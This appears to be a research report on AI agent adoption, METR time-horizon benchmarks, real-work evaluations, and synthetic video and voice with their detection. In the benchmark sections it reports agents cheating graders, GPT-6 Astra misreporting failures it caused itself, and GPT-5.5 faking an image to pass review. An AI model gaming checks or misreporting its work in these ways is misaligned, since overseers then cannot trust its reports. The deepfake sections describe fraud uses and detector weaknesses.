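| Adults who trust generative AI to handle transactions for them | 23% | Reported Nov 2026 | Wahba |
| Rise in visits from AI tools to US shopping sites (referrals) | More than 800% in a year | Black Friday 2025 | Nawrocki |
| Orders that agents placed | About 1 in 6,150 | Black Friday 2026 | Manic |
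| Value of agents' orders through Stripe | $20 million | Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026 | Landymore |

The first two rows come from Wahba (2026), *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. The 23% of adults who would trust an agent is far larger than the share who can have bought anything through one, so reluctance is clearly not the only obstacle. Many of these people had probably never been offered a convenient agent.

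Growth from this low base has been very fast. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season, and 16 times as many at the end of November as at the start of September. Forter sells products to shops that worry about agents, and it publishes the multiple without the number of orders behind it. Much of the increase came from one product, Muse, which first appeared on Forter's network in the week of 21 September and was placing 53% of agent orders by the last week of November. The share of agent orders that went through shops' ordinary pages rose from 15% to 80% in under three months, mostly because Muse buys that way. A single launch can evidently change these figures a great deal, so a curve fitted to them would be of little use for forecasting.

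Stripe's own data show a similar surge. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*, reports that agents spent 95% more on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, with 71% more purchases and 49% more shoppers. Most of the growth in purchases therefore came from additional people, and a third of the day's agent shoppers were new to agent shopping. Some of them presumably came for the sales and won't return, and all online shopping rises on Black Friday.

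If agents' share of orders rose tenfold in each of the next two years, they would place about one in 60 Black Friday orders in 2028. That would still be a small part of retail, but a fault shared by the agents could affect a great many people. Growth could well be slower, because companies can withdraw products. According to Activant Capital, by June 2026 at least one AI company had dropped purchases inside its assistant, citing a lack of flexibility, and gone back to sending users to shops. Meta has a strong reason to persist, since it hopes that transaction fees will cover the cost of offering Muse for free. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, calls agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" and says that customers seem to be coming back.

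People currently probably approve most agent purchases one by one, because Muse places about half of the orders and asks for approval when it pays through Link. Coders gave up step-by-step approval as they gained experience, and shoppers might do the same for groceries or printer ink. About 26% of agent orders on Forter's network already cost less than $50. However, Anthropic cautions that habits from coding may spread slowly to work that is harder to check.

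Evidence on agents that manage people's accounts is thinner. Anthropic's sample includes agents that monitor email for urgent messages and agents that send meeting reminders, and Anthropic rates both as highly autonomous and low in risk. Stein found that the most downloaded server among high-stakes action tools used worldwide lets an agent send email and change permissions in Google Workspace. Neither source shows how many people have given an agent this kind of access. Payment records can't show this either, because reading email or changing permissions on a shared folder doesn't create a transaction.

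## Tests of how much work agents can do alone

Logs and payment records measure how much people let agents do, which may be much less than the agents could do. In a controlled test, researchers give an agent a task, leave it alone and grade the result. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

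### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Understanding AI gives an example that takes about eight hours, which is to write custom code for graphics chips for a program that handles trade executions.
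2. An agent attempts every task six times. Software scores the results, and people review runs in which the agent may have satisfied the scoring program without doing the job.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic. If t is the length of a task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve, then

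chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

If an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), its 50% horizon is h and its 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/b). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a METR report from May 2026 in which the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. A task therefore has to be about eight times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%, which gives a shallow curve with a b of about 0.67.

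A 12-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Like the agents, the professionals had no earlier knowledge of the projects, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer.

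### The latest values

On 8 May 2026, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Less than three weeks earlier, the highest value was 1.5 hours, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Also on 8 May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

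METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is presumably the 50% horizon, so it isn't comparable with the 3 hours 6 minutes. In Metavert's figures, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a 40-hour week would correspond to an 80% horizon of four to ten hours.

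The doubling time depends on which models and tasks METR includes. The first three rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the last from Faisal.

| Models included | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days (162 to 223) |
| 2023 onwards, 228 tasks | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards, 228 tasks | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | About 110 days (3.6 months) |

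The values are much less certain than the growth rates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other lengths were estimates. Agents also cheat, and on review METR's staff rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Choices in the analysis also affect the values. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its model lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

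*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

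*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's newer task set, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of about an hour, so nearly all of the easier progress happened between those two releases. A trend that starts in 2023 includes that progress and may make later growth look easier than it will be.

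### An extrapolation to the end of 2028

There are 968 days between 8 May 2026 and 31 December 2028. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate from 3.1 hours, then

80% horizon at the end of 2028 = 3.1 hours × 2^(968 ÷ doubling time in days)

If the doubling time is 196 days, the horizon doubles 4.9 times and reaches about 95 hours, or a little over two working weeks. If it is 110 days, the horizon doubles 8.8 times and reaches about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work. The calculation assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, which METR says has been roughly true.

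The projection depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting value. If the 3.1-hour estimate were off by a factor of 2.3, the horizon would reach any given length four to eight months earlier or later, but the two doubling times give projected horizons that differ by a factor of 15. Even at the slower rate, the horizon would pass eight hours in early 2027, whereas the median expert in a survey that spring gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030.

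METR sees no sign of a slowdown so far, but the early part of an S-curve also looks like steady doubling. METR notes that tiny differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of the curve's ceiling. The data therefore can't show whether growth will level off before 2028.

### Why 80% is too unreliable for unsupervised payments

Suppose an agent pays an invoice in five steps. It reads the amount, identifies the supplier, matches the invoice to an order, checks the bank details and sends the money. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all five succeed with probability p^5. The last column below applies this to 500 invoices a day, the limit of Microsoft's Payables Agent.

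| Success rate per step | Chance that all five succeed | Failed invoices per day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 336 |
| 95% | 77% | 113 |
| 99% | 95% | 25 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 2.5 |
| 99.98% | 99.9% | 0.5 |

An agent with an 80% horizon of three hours should do better than the first row, because each of these steps would take a clerk only a minute or two. On the curve above, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, an agent completes a two-minute task 98% of the time. Five such steps would all succeed 91% of the time, so about one invoice in eleven would still go wrong. This figure is rough because the curve comes from software tasks and fits worst at short lengths. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

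The multiplication may also be too pessimistic. Failures tend to fall on the same difficult tasks, as GPT-5's results show. If the same awkward invoices caused every failure, a success rate of 80% per step would mean 80% overall instead of 33%, and a company could learn to send those invoices to a clerk. When a step fails, the agent may also stop and ask for help instead of making a wrong payment. Better checks can make payments safer without a better model. If each step works 98% of the time and a separate check catches nine in ten of the faults, about 1% of invoices would go through wrong, or five a day.

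A company could measure an agent's failure rate itself. To be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than one invoice in a thousand wrong, the company would need to see it process about 3,000 in a row without an error. At 500 invoices a day, that would take six days of running the agent alongside the clerks before letting it pay anyone, provided those days include the usual range of odd invoices.

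### Tests on real work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standard they expect of employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks and that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

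In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones named in its title. None of the six met the employee standard, although those two lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI does 65% of the job, because the items the models pass may be the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under test. Someone reading only the write-up could miss the cause of the failures, so a reviewer might have to repeat much of the work. However, eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and the graders were assessing systems that could replace them and their colleagues.

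The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, according to the technology news site The Decoder, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the median project takes a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's output with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work.

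The best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase came from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticises the work and the first revises it.

Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, a quarter of the average project value of $600. But at a 15.8% success rate, a client who tried it on every project could spend up to about $950 per acceptable result, and would also have to check all the failures. The cost would be much lower if the client could tell in advance which projects the agent would complete successfully.

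Office work with scattered information is harder still. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from multi-week projects with thousands of emails, chat threads and transcripts. Claude Fable 5 had the best results but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Scores are much higher on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents operate a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

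OpenAI and Google have also published data on how AI performs in their own internal work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% success, extrapolated METR horizons for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes. The 26.7-hour estimate is probably too high, since the Mythos horizon would have had to double every 37 days to reach it. But doubling every 110 days would still give about 6.4 hours, roughly 30 times OpenAI's internal horizon.

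Some of that gap may be due to the requests rather than the models. Suppose that 15% of real requests are impossible or too vague to satisfy. A model then has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the shallow curve above, this alone would make the 80% horizon one-eighth as long. Naam considers the objection about impossible tasks but still concludes that the benchmark trend is badly misleading. The trend is at least a poor guide to how agents perform on the ordinary, untidy work that employees give them.

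### Why tasks with automatic checks give higher scores

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check. Software can test millions of attempts at a coding task, but people cannot grade research plans at that scale. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify an answer. Coding agents also use such checks to correct their own work.

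Automatic scoring can also be too generous. METR found that agents score substantially lower when graders judge the whole result than when an algorithm does the scoring. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for freelance projects and calibrated it on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the 6.3% that human judges passed. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, which takes the same computer skills that agents lack.

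METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Task length is a poor measure of difficulty outside software. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates don't fall as projects get longer. Agents finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore chose not to calculate a time horizon for freelance work. An extrapolated horizon of 95 or 1,400 hours wouldn't mean agents could take over every job made up of shorter tasks.

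### From test scores to deployment

Tests are most useful for predicting which tasks organisations will hand over first. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate their chart-making. A rise in an agent's score on a task from 40% to 65% might change little, since a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, but a smaller rise that makes the output acceptable can change the work within weeks. The share of tasks that pass is therefore more useful for forecasting than the average score. The pass rate on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in less than a year, but its growth will have to slow because another sixfold rise would take it to nearly 100%.

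Most of these tests don't cover people working with an agent. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result, but it suggests that better models can save a lot of labour while a person stays in charge. Agents could therefore spread widely at low levels of autonomy even if their scores for working alone stay well below 100%.

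The tests also can't show whether an organisation will let an agent act. British financial firms already use agents widely but rarely give them much autonomy, and a longer time horizon wouldn't by itself determine who pays for a mistaken trade. The scores don't measure how much harm an error does. An agent that fails one task in five would score 80% whether it failed by producing an ugly chart or by paying a fraudster.

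## Tests of synthetic audio and video, and of the people who see and hear it

Tests of synthetic video and audio have to include people, because the effects depend on whether viewers and listeners take a clip for a real recording. In two 2026 experiments, people recognised a little under 60% of generated clips as synthetic, on average. The rate varied a great deal with how the clip was made and which program made it.

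### How the generators work

Most current video models use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step. Ten seconds of 720p video contain more than 200 million pixels, too many to handle directly, so the generator works only on a much smaller grid of numbers. Another network learns to compress clips into this grid and to rebuild the video from it.

During training, developers mix noise into real clips that have captions. In one common version, the mixture is

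noisy clip = (1 − t) × clean clip + t × noise

where t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the noisy clip, the value of t and the caption, and learns to predict the noise minus the clean clip. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly subtracts a small part of the predicted difference until t reaches 0.

Suppose one number in the grid should be 0.8 and the noise there is −0.4. Halfway through, at t = 0.5, the grid contains 0.2. A perfect network would predict a difference of −1.2. Moving from t = 0.5 to t = 0.25 subtracts a quarter of that difference, which gives 0.5, and another step of the same size gives 0.8. Real predictions are imperfect, and many different clips would fit the same caption, so generators usually take more, smaller steps.

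The model keeps people and objects consistent by processing all the frames together. It divides the video into blocks, each covering a small patch of the picture for a few frames, and uses an operation called attention to combine information from all the blocks. A woman's sleeve can therefore look the same in the last second as in the first. In *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, Lyu (2026), a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, explains that newer models also separate a person's identity from motion, so they can apply the same movement to different people. Lyu writes that these models no longer produce the flicker and the warping around the eyes and jaw that once exposed deepfakes.

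Attention is also one reason clips are short. If every block is compared with every other, doubling the length of a clip quadruples the number of comparisons. Developers can avoid this by making a video in pieces, each continuing from the last, but small errors then build up and a face may slowly change. Live generators have to work in roughly this way because they show the start of a scene before the user has asked for the rest.

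Early video models produced silent clips, and users added sound with separate software. Many newer models compress both sound and picture and remove noise from them together, so that a slam is heard when the door shuts.

A voice-cloning model first trains on recordings of many speakers to learn how voices differ. It then converts a short sample of a new voice into a numerical description of features such as pitch, tone and accent, and generates speech that fits both the description and a written text. The sample can be short because the model has already learned how speech works in general. Lyu says a few seconds are now enough for a convincing clone with natural rhythm, pauses and breathing.

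### Length, resolution and sound

By November 2026, built-in sound was expected as a baseline and clips of 15 to 30 seconds were standard, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), a summary of a ranking of the leading models. The clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney used in *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how people judge generated videos, typically lasted 5 to 10 seconds. Sora 2 and Veo 3 both came out in 2025, so the usual length has roughly tripled in a little over a year.

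| System | Released | Longest clip | Highest resolution | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | November 2026 | 15 seconds, or 30 with extensions | 4K, by upscaling | Yes |
| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | Autumn 2026 | 30 seconds | 4K | Stereo, with lip sync in several languages |
| MAGI-2 (Sand.ai) | November 2026 | 30 seconds | 1080p | Dialogue, effects and music |

The details of Google's model come from two sources titled *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, one by Nangia (2026) and one by TrustList. *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (gen-ai.news, 2026) covers Kling, and *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (Faisal, 2026) covers MAGI-2. These sources mostly report the companies' own specifications, which give the maximum a system can produce but not how often the result is usable.

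If clip length kept tripling every year, models would make clips of several minutes in one pass by the end of 2028. Growth may well be slower, partly because of the computation attention requires and partly because few users need longer clips. Most shots in films and advertisements last a few seconds, and an editor can join them. Longer clips matter more for imitating footage that is normally uncut, such as security camera recordings or video calls.

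The research firm Artificial Analysis measures video quality by showing people two clips without naming the models, asking which they prefer, and converting the votes into scores with the Elo rating system from chess. Faisal reports that MAGI-2 averaged 1150.3 across four video tasks, compared with 998.5 for a smaller preview version released in August. On the usual Elo formula, that gap means people would prefer the newer model's clip about 71% of the time. This is a large gain in three months, though the newer model is about four times the size. The scores compare models with each other, not with real footage, so they can keep rising long after viewers can no longer tell generated clips from real ones.

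Live video generation has also improved quickly. 连线Insight's *三条路线、一个赛点* (2026), a Chinese report on the video industry, dates the first real-time model with 1080p output, PixVerse R1, to January 2026. By September, Visko had released Orbis, which streams 4K video continuously and accepts new instructions while it runs, according to gen-ai.news' *Visko launches Orbis, a new real-time AI video model* (2026). Lyu expected in January that software would soon synthesise entire participants in video calls. That is harder than streaming a landscape, because the figure has to react to what others say without a noticeable delay and look like the same person throughout a call, which might last 20 minutes rather than the 30 seconds of a short clip.

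### Price

Google lists its developer prices per second. The table converts them to prices per minute, using the price list as of August 2026 and, for Gemini Omni, TrustList's figures from November. Where prices depend on resolution, the table shows the price for 720p.

| Model | Sound | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | No | $21.00 |
| Veo 3.1 Standard | Yes | $24.00 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | Yes | $6.00 |
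| Veo 3.1 Lite | Yes | $3.00 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Yes | About $4.20 |

Google announced Veo 2 in December 2024. The standard version of its successor costs slightly more, though it adds sound, so nearly all the savings have come from lighter models. These produce good clips, though below the standard version's quality, for a fifth of the price or less.

Users can reduce costs further by drafting a clip at low resolution, correcting details with typed requests and paying for high resolution only at the end (杨, 2026, *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布*). Previously, they often had to generate the whole clip again to fix one mistake.

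If the price of a light model fell to a fifth again over the next two years, a minute of video with sound would cost about 80 US cents in late 2028. One Chinese company already advertises a price close to that. *价格从“元”降到“分”* (光锥智能, 2026) reports that Vidu Q4 Preview launched in October at prices starting from 0.09 yuan per second, or a little under 80 US cents per minute, though the lowest price probably doesn't cover the highest resolution. Further cuts hardly matter to a person making one clip, because the time spent writing the request is already worth more than the clip's price. They matter more to anyone making thousands of clips, such as an advertiser or a fraudster who wants a different video for each recipient.

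Synthetic speech costs far less than synthetic video. Google charges $20 per million audio tokens for its Gemini 3.1 Flash speech model, and each second of audio uses 25 tokens, so a minute costs 3 cents. In 2024, CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* put the cost of 30 minutes of speech in a chosen person's voice at less than $10, or up to 33 cents per minute. Google's price is for ordinary synthetic speech, not cloned voices, so the two figures don't show how fast prices have fallen. Neither price is likely to deter someone who wants to make a few calls.

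### Products that have closed

Video generators can become less available even as the technology improves. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power when the company wanted to focus on business products. Google is replacing Veo with Gemini Omni in its Gemini app, and since 3 December it has redirected requests for Omni 1.1 to version 1.2.

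Because products can close, a forecast about a named product is much riskier than a forecast about what some product will be able to do. Closures also make research out of date quickly. *Sure Enough to Share?* appeared in November 2026 and used clips from Sora 2, whose app had closed seven months earlier.

A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model in the same way, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it. In the November ranking summarised by gen-ai.news, at least one such model was in the top three for quality. If other companies closed their video generators for the same reasons OpenAI closed Sora, synthetic video would probably become less convenient to make, but it wouldn't disappear.

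### Experiments with viewers and listeners

The largest of these experiments comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Nearly 1,300 North Americans aged 18 to 85 judged whether images, audio clips and videos were authentic or synthetic. They were right 51.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was 49% for images, 51% for silent video, 54% for audio and 55% for video with sound.

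The best fakes were more convincing than the averages suggest. Only 10.7% of participants recognised the most deceptive image as synthetic. The most deceptive video with sound, a face swap posted on YouTube in April 2022, fooled 75.8%. Someone who wants to deceive people can make many versions and use only the best, so results for the most convincing items may be a better guide to deliberate deception than the average.

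People did worse when the speech was in a language they didn't know well. Younger participants did better than older ones, especially on audio and on video with sound. This is worrying because telephone fraud often targets older people. However, all the material dates from before April 2024, and newer generators have long surpassed the ones used in the study.

The best-known experiment on voices is *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). Listeners recognised about 60% of generated voices as generated. They judged a clone and a recording of the original speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

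The 80% figure probably matters more for fraud. A father who answers the phone is probably deciding whether he is hearing his daughter rather than whether he is hearing a computer, usually over a poor line and with no recording to compare. Lyu argues that voice cloning has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". Given the 60% figure, that is slightly too strong, but listeners in the experiment were expecting fakes, unlike the father.

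Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested newer video with 87 participants. The generated clips came from Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE, and were split equally among three methods: text-to-video, which starts from a written description; image-to-video, which animates a still picture; and outpainting, which extends real footage beyond its original frame. Participants had to label each clip real or generated, and were right 60% of the time.

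| Type of clip | Participants who called it generated |
|---|---|
| Image-to-video | 79% |
| Outpainting | 49% |
| Text-to-video | 43% |
| Real footage | 36% |

The last row is needed to interpret the others. Participants called 43% of text-to-video clips generated, but they also called 36% of real clips generated, so they barely distinguished the two. The image-to-video clips were much easier and raised the overall score considerably, to 60%. Because the newer test included some easier material than the CSIS study, people have probably not become better at detection since then.

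It is unclear how much of the difference is due to the method. If each of the three programs supplied one type of clip, the image-to-video clips may have been easy because that program was weaker. Sarfraz and colleagues also found that the effect of the method depended on whether the clip showed historical footage, film and media content, or natural scenes.

A third experiment, reported in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), did compare video generators. Twenty reviewers watched real and generated videos of crisis events without knowing their source, and labelled each "real", "uncertain" or "generated". They labelled 60.3% of the generated videos correctly and mistook 33.9% for real. They recognised 68.6% of the videos from four open-source generators and 52.9% of those from five closed ones.

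There were only twenty reviewers, but every one did better on the open-source videos. General suspicion couldn't explain the difference, since the same people judged both groups. They probably did better because the open programs were behind in quality. The open programs' position in the November ranking suggests that the quality gap is closing, in which case recognition of open-source video should fall towards the lower figure.

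### Why half is chance, and why the mix matters

Someone who flips a coin to choose between "real" and "generated" will be right half the time in the long run, whatever the mix of clips. An accuracy near 50% in a two-way choice therefore means people are doing no better than guessing, not that they can detect half of all fakes.

Accuracy also depends on how many fakes the researchers include:

accuracy = f × (share of fakes recognised) + (1 − f) × (share of real clips accepted)

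where f is the share of clips that are fake. The table applies this to the *Synthetic Realities* figures for text-to-video, with 43% of fakes recognised and 64% of real clips accepted.

| Share of clips that are fake | Viewers' accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "real" | Share of "generated" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 62% | 90% | 12% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 54% |
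| 90% | 45% | 10% | 91% |

The viewers are equally good at telling fake clips from real ones in every row. If one clip in a hundred is fake, they would do far better by trusting every clip, and about 99 of every 100 clips they reject would be genuine. Distrust of real footage is therefore a large part of the problem wherever fakes are still rare.

Laboratory tests usually use equal numbers of real and generated clips. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), each participant watched ten real and ten generated videos after being told that some were generated. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) describes a design closer to ordinary viewing. Participants first watched 20 five-second clips, half of them generated, while doing a task about the content, and only later had to look for fakes.

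People scrolling on their phones aren't warned that a clip may be fake, so they probably miss more fakes than participants in experiments do. But they can see who posted a clip and look for other reports of the event, which most experiments don't allow. The sizes of these effects probably differ a lot between a joke about a celebrity and a video of a bombing.

*Sure Enough to Share?* reports that people who overestimate their ability to tell generated video from human-made video tend to be more willing to share videos. The result concerns intentions, and it doesn't show that overconfidence causes sharing. If the association holds for actual behaviour, the people who do most to spread videos may be poor at telling which ones are generated.

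### Automatic detectors

Detection software is trained on examples of real and generated material. It can find traces that people don't notice, such as regular patterns in the fine detail of a picture. Different generators leave different traces, so a detector that works well on the generators whose output it was trained on may fail on a newer one.

The crisis-video study tested AI models trained specifically to detect generated video. On average, they caught 70.5% of clips made from text alone, 42.7% of those made from text and a first frame, and 28.3% of those made from a first and last frame, so detection fell as users supplied more frames.

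This comparison is between methods of generation, so it is only indirect evidence about new generators. But it shows that a detector's headline score can fall by more than half when the generation method changes. Among older kinds of detector, some did better and others worse as the method changed, which makes it hard for a newsroom to know which one to trust.

People and detectors seem to have trouble with different types of clips. In *Synthetic Realities*, people found image-to-video clips the easiest to recognise and text-to-video clips the hardest, roughly the reverse of the detectors' results. Different programs and subjects could explain some of this contrast. If it is real, a person and a detector together would catch more than either alone, provided the person doesn't just defer to the software.

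Material from actual disputes is harder than test material. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a group of experts who examine suspicious recordings for journalists and fact-checkers. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, describe several of its cases:

- A video supposedly showing strikes in Tehran was a recording of security footage playing on a monitor. Filming the screen had removed the original file's data and blurred the traces that detectors use.
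- Detectors built to analyse faces were of little use for explosions, fires and night operations.
- A genuine video in a Georgian court case triggered a detector because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle.
- Detectors were less accurate for Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, which were missing from their training data.

Audio was the most common kind of manipulation in these cases and the most difficult to assess. Background noise and people talking over one another lowered the detectors' confidence. In one case, experts cloned a Bolivian businessman's voice and compared the clone with the disputed recording. The comparison was informative, but it required specialist skill and authentic recordings of the speaker, which are much easier to find for a president than for a village official.

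People send in the recordings they can't resolve themselves, so these cases are not a random sample and probably make detectors look worse than they would on average clips. But false alarms and misses do the most harm in disputes like these, so an average over easy clips would also be misleading.

### Which weaknesses could last beyond 2028

Visible and audible faults will probably be rare in the output of the leading systems by the end of 2028. *Sure Enough to Share?* found obvious mismatches between sound and picture in many clips from 2025 models, but Google says its November model has clearer lip sync and less distortion when the camera moves. Developers have a strong incentive to fix such faults, because viewers notice them when voting in blind comparisons. Advice to look for strange hands or flickering faces will soon be out of date, and may already give people false confidence.

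AI video generators may take longer to get precise movement right. In January 2026, The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* reported that none of the leading platforms' videos showed the dances its journalists had asked for. Blind votes put less pressure on developers to fix this, since a viewer who doesn't know the dance can still prefer a video that shows the wrong one. The weakness limits choreographers more than people who make deceptive videos, because a fake video of a politician falling down the stairs needs only a plausible fall.

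Live synthetic video of a person is the hardest case to predict. Systems in 2026 can stream at high resolution, and voice cloning needs only seconds of audio, so a convincing short call seems likely by 2028. Imitating someone throughout a long conversation with a person who knows them well is much harder, and may remain unreliable for some years.

Detectors' trouble with new generators and poor copies will probably last longest, because companies keep releasing models and platforms keep compressing uploads. Generators may also leave fewer traces as they improve. Small edits to real pictures leave even fewer, and Wojciak and anlen describe them as exceptionally difficult to detect.

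However good generators become, investigators can still check a recording against facts outside the file. If a video shows a fake explosion in a busy square, no one who was there will have matching footage, and the buildings will still be standing the next morning. Cloning a person's voice doesn't give the caller that person's memories. But checking takes time, and a frightened relative or a trader watching the news may act within minutes.

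## Incident records and counts of synthetic media

The best-known estimate of how much synthetic media is circulating is that people shared 500,000 deepfakes in 2023 and 8 million in 2025. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, Lyu (2025) credited these totals to the cybersecurity firm DeepStrike and reported annual growth "nearing 900%". That growth rate is wrong, and the totals are little better than guesses.

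### Where the 8 million comes from

The estimate of 8 million came from the UK government, not DeepStrike. Earlier versions of DeepStrike's own page of figures, *Deepfake Statistics 2026* (Khalil, 2025), repeated the estimate, and other articles then credited it to the firm. A November 2026 update to the page identifies the government as the source.

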